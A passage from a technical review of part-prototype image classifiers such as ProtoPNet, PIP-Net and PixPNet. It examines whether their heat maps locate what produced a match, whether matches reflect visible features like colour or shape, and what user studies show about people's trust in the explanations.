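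An earlier evaluation of PIP-Net found its prototypes much more consistent than Schlinge and colleagues did, but it used only the ten training patches closest to each prototype, whereas they used the whole test set. A prototype can have ten very similar best matches and still respond to other things in ordinary photographs, so a user who sees only the best matches may think it is more consistent than it is.

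Measures of how much the highlighting fell on the background also conflicted. ProtoPNet's highlighted regions overlapped the background less than those of the other two networks, but the difference in average highlighting strength between the bird and the background was nearly the same for all three.

All these results come from networks that Schlinge and colleagues knew they had not trained optimally. The networks' accuracies on birds and cars were mostly 5 to 10 points below the original reports, and PIP-Net had a 7 × 7 grid instead of its usual 28 × 28. A coarser grid could well make its prototypes less specific, which may partly explain the low consistency.

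Better training would not remove every conflict between the measures, because they test different parts of the explanation. Compactness is about whether a few matches can account for the prediction, output-completeness is about where a match arose, and consistency is about what a prototype stands for. PIP-Net's few positive weights make its matches easy to add up, but the weights could be the same even if each prototype encoded a mixture of beak, branch and sky.

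## Whether the highlighted region is what produced the match

ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 activation map, enlarged and laid over the photograph, is accurate only if each latent patch depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. The network's design does not guarantee this, and several research groups have measured the maps' errors and tried to correct them.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can influence it, and it grows with every layer. A 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its eight neighbours, so the field is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 5 pixels wide after two. If a layer halves the width and height of the grid, neighbouring positions in the next layer are twice as far apart in the photograph, so the field grows twice as fast from there.

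Five 3 × 3 layers that each halve the grid can turn 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid. Each latent patch then depends on an area up to 63 pixels wide, but the enlarged map shows it as a square only 32 pixels wide. With 25 layers, five at each grid size, the receptive field is 311 pixels wide, and the middle patch can depend on every pixel in the photograph.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that most backbones in earlier part-prototype networks have an average receptive field of 100% of the image. VGG19 has the smallest average receptive field, at about 70%. Yet the rectangle that ProtoPNet displays is based on the top 5% of pixels in the heat map.

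A large receptive field does not prove that the rectangle is wrong, because a distant pixel within the field may have almost no effect on the latent patch. However, nothing in ProtoPNet's training rewards the network for keeping information in its original place. The cluster and separation costs ignore position, and so does the step that picks the highest of a prototype's 49 scores. Rearranging the 49 latent patches would therefore leave every class score unchanged but move the region that the heat map highlights. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* gives the example of swapping the grid's rows and columns.

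### A counterexample with nine pixels

Wolf and colleagues prove that the highlighted place can be completely wrong. Their example is a 3 × 3 image whose top-left pixel is 1 and whose other pixels are 0. It passes through two convolutional layers, each with a 3 × 3 filter that has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Such a filter copies the value diagonally above and to the left of the position it is centred on:

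$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first layer applies its filter at every position, which moves the 1 from the corner to the centre. The second layer skips every other position, so it applies its filter only at the four corners. At the bottom-right corner, the filter copies the 1 from the centre. At the other three corners, it reaches beyond the edge of the grid, where the network fills in zeros.

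Enlarging the 2 × 2 result to 3 × 3 highlights the bottom-right of the image, even though the highlighted value comes entirely from the top-left pixel. Changing any of the other eight pixels would not affect the output.

Wolf and colleagues chose these filters by hand. One example is enough to disprove a general rule, but it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like this.

The example violates the dummy axiom because the bottom-right pixel gets a high attribution without affecting the output. According to Wolf and colleagues, the map violates completeness because the network uses only the closest latent patch for each prototype, while the map shows the scores of all 49 patches. Its values therefore do not add up to the match score.

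The logarithm in the similarity score is a problem for linearity. Suppose two regions of a photograph each contribute 0.01 to a squared distance of 0.02. Removing one contribution raises the similarity score by about 0.7, and then removing the other raises it by about another 4.6. Equal contributions to the distance therefore become unequal contributions to the score, so an attribution map for the distance cannot simply be rescaled into a map for the class. Wolf and colleagues conclude that, without the logarithm, the step from distances to class scores would satisfy all the axioms, and only the maps would need fixing.

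### Shapley values for each match

Their replacement, ProtoPFaith, starts with a modified ProtoPNet. They remove the logarithm, so each class's logit is the negative of a weighted sum of distances. They also clip the values in each latent patch to between 0 and 1, and they can calculate exactly how this clipping changes a mean and variance.

After training, they convert every layer into a version that passes on means and variances, which DASP needs to approximate Shapley values. They can then estimate how much each pixel contributes to the distance between a prototype and its closest latent patch. Because the logits are linear in the distances, they can multiply each prototype's map by its weight and add the results to get a map for the whole class.

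Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map with their deletion test, in which more negative scores are better. ProtoPNet's maps scored −0.0004 on bird photographs, and ProtoPFaith's scored −3.72. The respective scores were −0.0018 and −1.85 on dog photographs, and −0.0014 and −8.82 on chest X-rays. In all eight combinations of backbone and dataset, ProtoPFaith's score was more than a thousand times larger in magnitude.

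ProtoPNet's near-zero scores are a bad result because they mean that deleting the pixels its maps ranked highest hardly moved the latent patch away from the prototype.

The factor of a thousand is less informative, partly because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The test also favours ProtoPFaith, because the method estimates the effect of replacing pixels with baseline values, and the test replaces pixels with zeros. An enlarged 7 × 7 map is smooth, so its top-ranked pixels are adjacent and carry similar information. A pixel-level method can choose scattered pixels, and deleting those may disrupt the encoder more than deleting the same number of adjacent pixels.

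The scores are also hard to compare across datasets. The printed formula adds the results for every class, prototype and step, then divides by roughly the sum of the numbers of classes, prototypes and steps instead of their product, so the scores are not average distances. The most extreme pair, −0.00001 and −31.9, comes from a chest X-ray network that had learned only three distinct prototypes, so copies of the same prototype counted more than once.

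ProtoPFaith has other drawbacks. It explains a network that omits the logarithm, so anyone who already uses an ordinary ProtoPNet would need to train a new one to get the full benefit. The Shapley values are approximate, partly because DASP treats the numbers in a latent patch as independent. Processing each image took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

The maps are also harder to interpret, as Wolf and colleagues admit. They spread over most of the image and often include a lot of background, although the outline of the animal or parts such as the beak are usually visible. Wolf and colleagues can no longer show a prototype as a small crop, but they argue that the maps are diffuse because the prototypes encode most of the image. If so, a crop of just a bird's head would misrepresent the prototype, however it was chosen.

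On the chest X-rays, nearly all of ProtoPNet's prototype maps highlighted the background. ProtoPFaith's maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine. A doctor would learn more from ProtoPFaith's maps, but they still wouldn't show clearly which signs of pneumonia the network used.

### Tracing a score back through the layers

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, had already proposed a much cheaper method, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which Schlinge and colleagues later used for their heat maps. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed:

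$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_j$ is its total input and $z_{ij}$ is the part that came from unit $i$. If three units contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a $z_j$ of 10, and $R_j$ is 5, they receive relevances of 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Repeating this for each layer distributes the relevance among the pixels. PRP starts from the similarity score of one prototype and uses an additional rule for the layer that calculates the similarity.

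Gautam and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ProtoPNet trained on photographs in which many horses appear above a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's map highlights the lower left corner, which contains both grass and the watermark, while the PRP map concentrates on the watermark's text. On a test photograph, ProtoPNet's map spreads across the image, while the PRP map again emphasises the text. If the PRP maps are right, the "horse" prototype partly encodes a watermark. The maps alone are not proof, but erasing the watermark and measuring the score again would test this.

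Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They trained ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. For each match, they ranked the pixels by the usual enlarged map, by PRP, and by the input multiplied by SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They then deleted up to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1% and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. They measured the score at the original grid position, so that a new best match elsewhere in the image could not replace it.

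The table shows the average share of the score that remained, calculated from their results for networks with a ResNet-50 backbone. Lower values are better, and a map that highlighted only irrelevant pixels would leave 100% of the score.

| Network and images | Prototypes, enlarged map | Prototypes, PRP | Test images, enlarged map | Test images, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 39.0% | 31.0% | 71.0% | 60.5% |
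| ProtoPNet, cars | 45.5% | 30.5% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 98.0% | 76.5% | 95.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 96.0% | 75.0% | 90.5% | 71.0% |

PRP did better in every row, and SmoothGrad also beat the enlarged map. But the gap for ProtoPNet on birds is modest, far smaller than the factor of a thousand that Wolf and colleagues found. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that cropping makes the bird fill more of the image, so even a poor map is likely to overlap it.

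The similarity formula probably matters too. On a prototype's own training image, ProtoPNet's score starts at 9.21, and a squared distance of only 0.01 cuts it in half. Any damage near the right place will therefore lower the score sharply. ProtoTree calculates similarity as $e^{-d^2}$, which falls by just 1% for the same change. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's score falls more slowly because its prototypes depend on larger areas of the image, but at least part of the difference may come from the formula.

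They also examined how much of the image a match depends on in practice. With a ResNet-50 backbone, deleting less than 2% of the pixels in PRP's order removed over 80% of the average ProtoPNet prototype's score. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, the same drop required deleting about 7%. So a latent patch that can depend on the entire photograph may depend mostly on a small area. The caution about the formula applies here too, because an 80% fall in ProtoPNet's score corresponds to a squared distance of only about 0.19, and the remaining pixels could still make a considerable difference to the latent patch.

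Misplaced highlights can make a network seem to rely on the background more than it does. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the highlighted pixels fell on the bird. With ProtoTree's enlarged maps, this happened for 35.4% of prototypes and 51.9% of matches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the figures changed much less, from 2.0% to 1.3% of prototypes and from 8.8% to 8.0% of test matches.

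PRP could also understate how often the network's matches depend on the background. Some forms of relevance propagation are mathematically equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues found that this product can preserve an object's outline even when the network's weights are random. If a sharp bird stands in front of a blurred background, a method that favours edges will usually highlight the bird. The deletion results suggest that PRP finds pixels that matter to the match, but they do not establish that only 0.5% of ProtoTree's matches depend on the background.

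### Changing the photograph outside the box

If the highlighted box contains everything that produced a match, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they found the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the prototype's score as much as possible.

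They measured how far the score fell and how far the box moved. They calculated the movement as 1 minus the ratio of the area where the old and new boxes overlap to the total area they cover. They also counted how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one, and measured the network's accuracy on the altered photographs.

For an ordinary ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average and the box moved by 24.0%. On average, 13.5 more prototypes of wrong species outscored the original prototype, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The region outside the box can therefore influence both the match and the prediction.

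This test measures the effect of the worst change that the search could find, which may not be the worst possible. Small, carefully chosen changes can mislead most neural networks, so a fall of 23.7% does not mean that the background supplied 23.7% of the score in the original photograph. The result does show that pixels outside the box can affect the score.

Sacha and colleagues also proposed a remedy that keeps the network's structure. During training, they pass each image through the network twice. The second time, they black out everything outside the region that one of the correct class's prototypes highlights. An additional cost penalises any difference between the two similarity maps:

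$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2$$

Here $s$ is the map for the full image and $\bar{s}$ is the map for the masked one. Sacha and colleagues combine this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The table compares the ordinary networks with the versions they considered best. All use a ResNet-34 backbone.

| Network | Fall in score | Movement of the box | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
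|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

The remedy worked well for ProtoPNet and hardly at all for ProtoPool. None of the selected versions lost accuracy, partly because of how the settings were chosen. Masking augmentation alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6% and reduced the fall in score to 5.0%. Adding the strongest alignment penalty reduced the fall further, to 1.7%, but lowered accuracy by about two points. With the strongest penalty and no masking augmentation, ProtoPNet's accuracy was about 73%. For ProtoTree, the same strength with masking reduced accuracy to 72.4%, so Sacha and colleagues chose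 a weaker setting. Calculating the alignment penalty also increased training time by about 40% on average.

TesNet was fairly stable even before the remedy. Sacha and colleagues found similar results after removing the special terms from its training, so they think the stability comes from how it compares vectors. It projects each latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. However, the percentages depend on the formula as well as the network. ProtoTree's score fell much less than ProtoPNet's, yet its accuracy fell by 12.1 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. The fall in score is therefore more useful for judging the remedy's effect on one network than for comparing networks.

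A smaller receptive field also seemed to help. With a VGG16 backbone, the ordinary ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0%, although its accuracy on the original photographs was lower, at 71.0%.

### Limiting the receptive field

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* builds the limit into the network's design. Its network, PixPNet, takes latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each patch depends on a smaller part of the photograph. A program computes the exact receptive field of each patch, and the explanation highlights that whole field instead of a region from the enlarged grid. To make a heat map, PixPNet assigns each similarity score to all the pixels in the patch's receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

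The paper tests the maps by starting with random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order the map ranks them. With a good map, restoring only a few pixels should recover the original similarity score. The table compares PixPNet's maps with enlarged maps on the same trained networks, using uncropped bird photographs.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, enlarged map | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map |
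|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, up to its fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG16, up to its fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG13, up to its fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 29.5% |
| VGG16, up to its fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG19, up to its fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

PixPNet's maps should do well on this test by construction, because a latent patch's similarity score must return to its original value once every pixel in the patch's receptive field is restored. The enlarged maps' poor results are more surprising. In the first network in the table, each latent patch depends on at most a modest part of the photograph, yet with the enlarged map, the score recovered only after 84.1% of the pixels were restored.

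PRP gave mixed results. On a shortened ResNet-18, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map and 4.1% for PixPNet's map. On a shortened ResNet-50, it needed all the pixels and did slightly worse than the enlarged map. These results seem to conflict with those of Xu-Darme and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. Deleting a few scattered pixels may spoil a match even when those pixels are not enough to recreate it from noise. The networks also differ, so these results do not settle which method is better in general.

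The choice of map can change how consistent a prototype appears. On the first network in the table, 48.1% of prototypes reliably highlighted the same bird part with enlarged maps and 66.9% did with PixPNet's maps, although the prototypes were identical. On the shortened ResNet-50, the share was lower with PixPNet's maps, at 47.9% compared with 53.5% with enlarged maps.

PixPNet's accuracy falls from 80.1% to 75.3% as its average receptive field shrinks from 70.4% to 9.7% of the image, although the paper's abstract claims better interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". The most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100%, so its highlighted region is correct but useless because it is the whole photograph. Even a field of 52.5% has the area of a square about 162 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is large for a region meant to show a beak.

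The comparison may be a little unfair to PixPNet, because the older networks' published accuracies may be slightly too high. The paper found that ProtoPNet's original code lets accuracy on the test photographs influence training, whereas PixPNet's settings depend only on separate validation photographs.

PixPNet's guarantee is also limited, because it only rules out influence from pixels outside the receptive field. If the field contains a head and some leaves, the explanation does not show whether the head, the leaves or both affected the match. PRP and Shapley values estimate which pixels mattered, but without the same guarantee, so someone could reasonably use one of them inside a restricted field.

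### Encoding patches separately

Some classifiers go further and process each patch as if it were a separate image. BagNet does this, as does MedicalPatchNet, a chest X-ray classifier from 2025. They don't use case-based reasoning, because they don't compare patches with prototypes, but they show how to avoid the problem of location. If a patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch, a map of the scores is accurate without tracing them back.

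The drawback is that no patch can represent a relationship between distant parts of the image. For example, a doctor judges whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. A classifier that scores small patches separately cannot make that comparison, so it can only add up local signs that tend to accompany an enlarged heart.

In vision transformers, attention can extend the receptive field to the whole photograph after a single layer. Two early part-prototype networks built on transformers, ProtoPFormer and ViT-NeT, also omit projection, so their prototypes do not correspond exactly to any training patch, and the user cannot be sure what a prototype represents or where the match arose. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* notes that designers usually justify omitting projection by the gain in accuracy. On uncropped bird images, the two networks reached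 about 85% accuracy, several points above any version of PixPNet.

IsoPartFormer, the transformer network that encodes each part of the bird separately, is highly accurate, which suggests that isolating the parts need not reduce accuracy as much as PixPNet's results imply. A stronger backbone may extract enough from each part to make up for the missing context. A network could also encode the parts separately but use the whole photograph to locate them, in which case the choice of region would need its own explanation.

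## Whether the match rests on what a person sees

A heat map can mark exactly the pixels that produced a match, and the viewer can still be wrong about why they matched. Neither the similarity score nor the pictures show whether the sparrow's head matched because of its stripes, its brown tone, the texture of its feathers, some blurred leaves in the marked area or even the way the file was saved.

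Training does not make the network judge similarity as people do, because the loss terms reward any encoder that keeps the species apart, whatever features it uses. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, note that people rely heavily on shape when they judge likeness. Some studies of image classifiers find a bias towards texture, while others find one towards shape or colour.

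### Photographs that differ only in compression

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. This can fail when patches that look different get a high score or patches that look the same get a low one.

The condition may be too strict, because a network that separates 200 species must respond to differences that most people would miss. It is also too weak, because a person and a network can agree that two red heads are similar even if the person is judging by colour and the network by texture. Hoffmann and colleagues argue in an appendix that a displayed match is meaningful only if the person and the network find the patches similar for the same reasons.

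Their main test used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint blocks and smudges. They picked 100 of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 at random and compressed all their photographs to 20% quality. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset's photographs came from different sources. They then trained one ProtoPNet for each of three backbones on the mixed collection.

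Hoffmann and colleagues took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and noted which prototype scored highest for each. They then gave the network the uncompressed original and recorded the same prototype's score. The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but in the printed examples the score dropped sharply. The scores did not all shrink in proportion. For three photographs, the researchers compared the 75 highest-scoring prototypes before and after, and the top few generally changed, so a user would have seen different reasons for what looked like the same picture.

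Accuracy changed too. In the table, "matching compression" means that the researchers compressed the test photographs of the same 100 species.

| Backbone | Ordinary ProtoPNet, original photographs | Half the species compressed in training, matching compression | Half the species compressed in training, original photographs | Random compression in training, original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
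| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

When the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern as the training photographs, the networks did better than ordinary ones, probably because the compression traces narrowed the choice to half of the species. On the original photographs, their accuracy fell below 50%. If they still recognised about 80% of the birds from the 100 species that were never compressed, they must have recognised only about 10% to 20% of the others. The explanations showed parts of birds matched with similar parts of other birds, and nothing in them pointed to the compression.

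The accuracy figures are strong evidence because they cover the whole test set. The evidence about similarity scores is weaker because Hoffmann and colleagues show examples where the effect appeared but report no average. They also added the misleading clue to the data themselves, so the experiment shows that ProtoPNet's explanations can hide such a clue, but not how often ordinary datasets contain one.

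The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the class. Accuracy on the original photographs recovered, and the scores became steadier, though not completely. But someone has to suspect compression before using this remedy, and the explanations would not have raised that suspicion.

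In a separate experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues found that similarity scores can change without a visible reason while the predicted species stays the same. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that people can manipulate the explanations of newer prototype networks too.

### Changing one visible feature at a time

Nauta and colleagues developed a way to find out which visible features a prototype responds to. They make five altered copies of each photograph. One copy has shifted hues, one has weaker colours and one has less contrast. In the fourth, a wave-like distortion bends the shapes, and in the fifth, a noise filter smooths away fine texture. They then measure how much each change lowers the similarity score:

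$$\phi_{\text{local}} = g - \hat{g}$$

Here $g$ is the score for the original photograph and $\hat{g}$ is the score for the altered one at the same grid position. If shifting the hue lowers a score from 4.0 to 2.5 and bending the shapes lowers it only to 3.8, the importance for that match is 1.5 for hue and 0.2 for shape.

To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over all the training photographs and weight each photograph by its original score:

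$$\phi_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{\text{local}}^{(k)}\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights matter because most photographs do not contain the part in question. Suppose one photograph has a score of 4 and a hue importance of 1.5, and another has a score of 0.5 and a hue importance of 0.1. The plain average of the two importances is 0.8, but weighting them by score gives about 1.34, which is closer to the value for the photograph that matches well.

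Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on the bird photographs. One prototype shows a bird's red, webbed feet, and a viewer might well assume that it represents webbed feet. The method assigned high importance to hue and low importance to shape. The researchers also checked the photographs of other species that scored highest for this prototype, which likewise suggested that it responds to red feet, whether or not they are webbed.

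A description of a prototype can be correct in general but wrong for a particular match. For one prototype, shape was the most important feature overall, but some test photographs matched it mainly because of hue, texture or contrast, a difference that the explanation "this looks like that" would not show.

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the five changes are not fully independent, because smoothing the texture can also soften outlines. They also set the strength of each change so that all five moved the encodings by the same average distance. This makes the changes comparable but hides overall differences between the features. If the network hardly responded to hue, the researchers would have had to shift the hue further to reach the same distance. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for identifying the feature the network relies on most.

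They also report that a t-test found no significant difference between the general scores calculated from the training photographs and those calculated from the test photographs. But the p-values they give are extremely small, which would normally indicate a difference. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the scores may still be stable, but this test does not show that they are.

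Despite these problems, the method tests the network's behaviour directly. Elhadri and colleagues recommend such controlled changes over asking a vision-language model to describe a match. A caption such as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring" records what the captioning model detected, which may be unrelated to why the prototype network gave a high score.

### Showing several patches for one prototype

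Another approach is to give the viewer more examples. If a prototype has five patches that show different parts of the bird, all in the same shade of blue, the viewer can reasonably guess that colour matters. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built this approach into the network with a method called ProtoConcepts.

A prototype in ProtoConcepts is a ball in the latent space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the ball can serve as its picture. For a network that uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula, the score becomes

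$$s = \min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d^2$ is the squared distance to the ball's centre and $r$ sets the ball's size. Once $d^2$ is below $r$, moving closer does not raise the score. With $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, patches at squared distances of 0.05 and 0.002 both score about 2.4, and a patch at 0.3 scores about 1.5.

The extra pictures are tied to the calculation because all patches inside the ball score the same. If one patch shows a red throat and another a grey one, that difference did not affect their scores. The nearest neighbours of a ProtoPNet prototype would not support this conclusion, since their scores can differ considerably.

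During training, Ma and colleagues pull several prototypes of the correct class towards each photograph, instead of only the closest one. They also penalise large balls, which would collect patches with too little in common to interpret. They skip projection and remove any ball that contains no training patch. If the starting radius is too small, many balls can end up empty. In one network with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 with any patches, and removing the rest lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, about 188 remained and accuracy was 85.2%.

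The method had little effect on accuracy. With a VGG19 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 78.0% without it and 77.9% with it.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet matched the bird's throat with a single patch showing a red throat, which suggests that red was the reason for the match. The ProtoConcepts version showed several patches, which together suggested a broader reason, a grey head and its transition to the body, with either red or grey on the throat. The two networks learned their prototypes separately, so the comparison does not prove that ProtoPNet's prototype ignored red, but it does show how a single picture can suggest too narrow a reason.

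To test whether people benefit from the explanations, Ma and colleagues used ten bird photographs and the two most probable species for each. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw the explanations for both species and were asked which one the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would give 50%, so even the ProtoConcepts result was only about 12 percentage points better than chance. The task also did not test whether people had identified the right feature.

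Extra pictures help only when the shared feature is visible. If Ma and colleagues had trained their network on Hoffmann and colleagues' half-compressed collection, a ball might have contained five heads that all carried compression traces. A viewer would have seen five similar heads and become more confident, mistakenly, that the network had matched them by how they looked.

### Training on two views of one photograph

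PIP-Net tries to make prototypes clearer during training. At each grid position, a softmax turns the encoder's output into one value per prototype, and these values add up to 1. Prototypes therefore compete for each position, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains in its account of a PIP-Net with 768 prototypes. In training, the network receives two altered views of the same photograph and a penalty if corresponding positions favour different prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek give the penalty as

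$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_i \log\left(z'_i \cdot z''_i\right)$$

where $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ are the lists of prototype values at position $i$ in the two views. With three prototypes, the values (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have a product of 0.73 and a penalty of about 0.31. If the second view gave (0.1, 0.9, 0), the product would be 0.18 and the penalty about 1.71. Two views that both gave a third to each prototype would agree perfectly but still have a penalty of 1.10, so the training also favours a clear choice of one prototype. A separate cost discourages the network from choosing the same prototype everywhere.

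The effect of this training depends on how the views differ. If one view is darker than the other, the penalty discourages prototypes that respond to brightness. It does not discourage prototypes that respond to a feature both views keep, such as a photographer's watermark. The penalty also does not compare different photographs, so it does not directly require the beaks of two birds to activate the same prototype. This may partly explain why Schlinge and colleagues found low consistency for PIP-Net across a whole test set.

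Later researchers are positive about PIP-Net but do not consider the problem solved. Carretero and colleagues credit it with more coherent explanations, but note that it requires two training stages and two extra loss terms. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes that represent no clear concept. Elhadri and colleagues also point out that with both PIP-Net and ProtoConcepts, the viewer still has to work out what the patches have in common.

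LucidPPN, a more recent network, separates colour from the other features, so its explanation can show how much colour contributed. According to Elhadri and colleagues, it does not explain the roles of shape and texture. Carretero and colleagues write that it first needs a separate model to find the parts of the object.

### How people judge the explanations

The largest user study of these networks is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021). Its 19 experiments covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. Most of the 950 participants knew little about machine learning. For the bird photographs, the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

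In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The last column of the table covers photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Picked the correct prediction out of four |
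|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever method explained them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a conclusion one has already been given. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since people believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the difference was only about 3 points.

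The study cannot show how much of this trust came from the explanations, because nobody judged the predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left out a group without explanations because a prediction with neither a species name nor an explanation would have had no useful information. People guessing at random would also have believed half of the wrong predictions, close to the 53.6% that participants believed for ProtoPNet.

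Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said that for a low-risk use they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and for a high-risk use, 10.9 points. They rated their understanding of the methods slightly lower after learning how they had done on the task.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of individual matches. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, so the two were almost unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and neither was statistically significant. Judging from their sizes and p-values, these correlations were probably calculated from about ten data points, so they are weak evidence about ProtoPNet.

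These experiments simplified the explanations. The ProtoPNet version left out the scores and weights, and the ProtoTree version asked people to make only the last two decisions in the tree. Davoodi and colleagues object to the missing scores and to the use of rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that did not produce the match. They also consider detailed rating scales unreliable because people interpret the options differently.

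They tested six part-prototype networks and a separate method for finding visual concepts, using photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs and their wild relatives. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test saw an outline around the area where the heat map exceeded 70%, rather than a rectangle. The workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the subject and, separately, whether the matched regions showed the same concept. In a third task, they saw the ten strongest matches for a photograph and guessed the network's prediction. The table shows the results for five of the networks.

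| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |

People usually found the prototypes sensible but judged most of the matches dissimilar, even for TesNet, which did best on this measure. Some of these failures may come from misplaced heat maps, since the outlines depend on them. The instructions also gave a face paired with a paw as an example of a bad match, so a real match based on fur texture would have counted as a failure.

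In the task reported in the last column, people also saw a class number and a relative confidence for every match, so they could find the most likely class without comparing any pictures. This is how the figures there can be high even though those beside them are low. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. The 96.0% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can follow its scoring, which is useful, but they can do this without understanding why any two patches matched.

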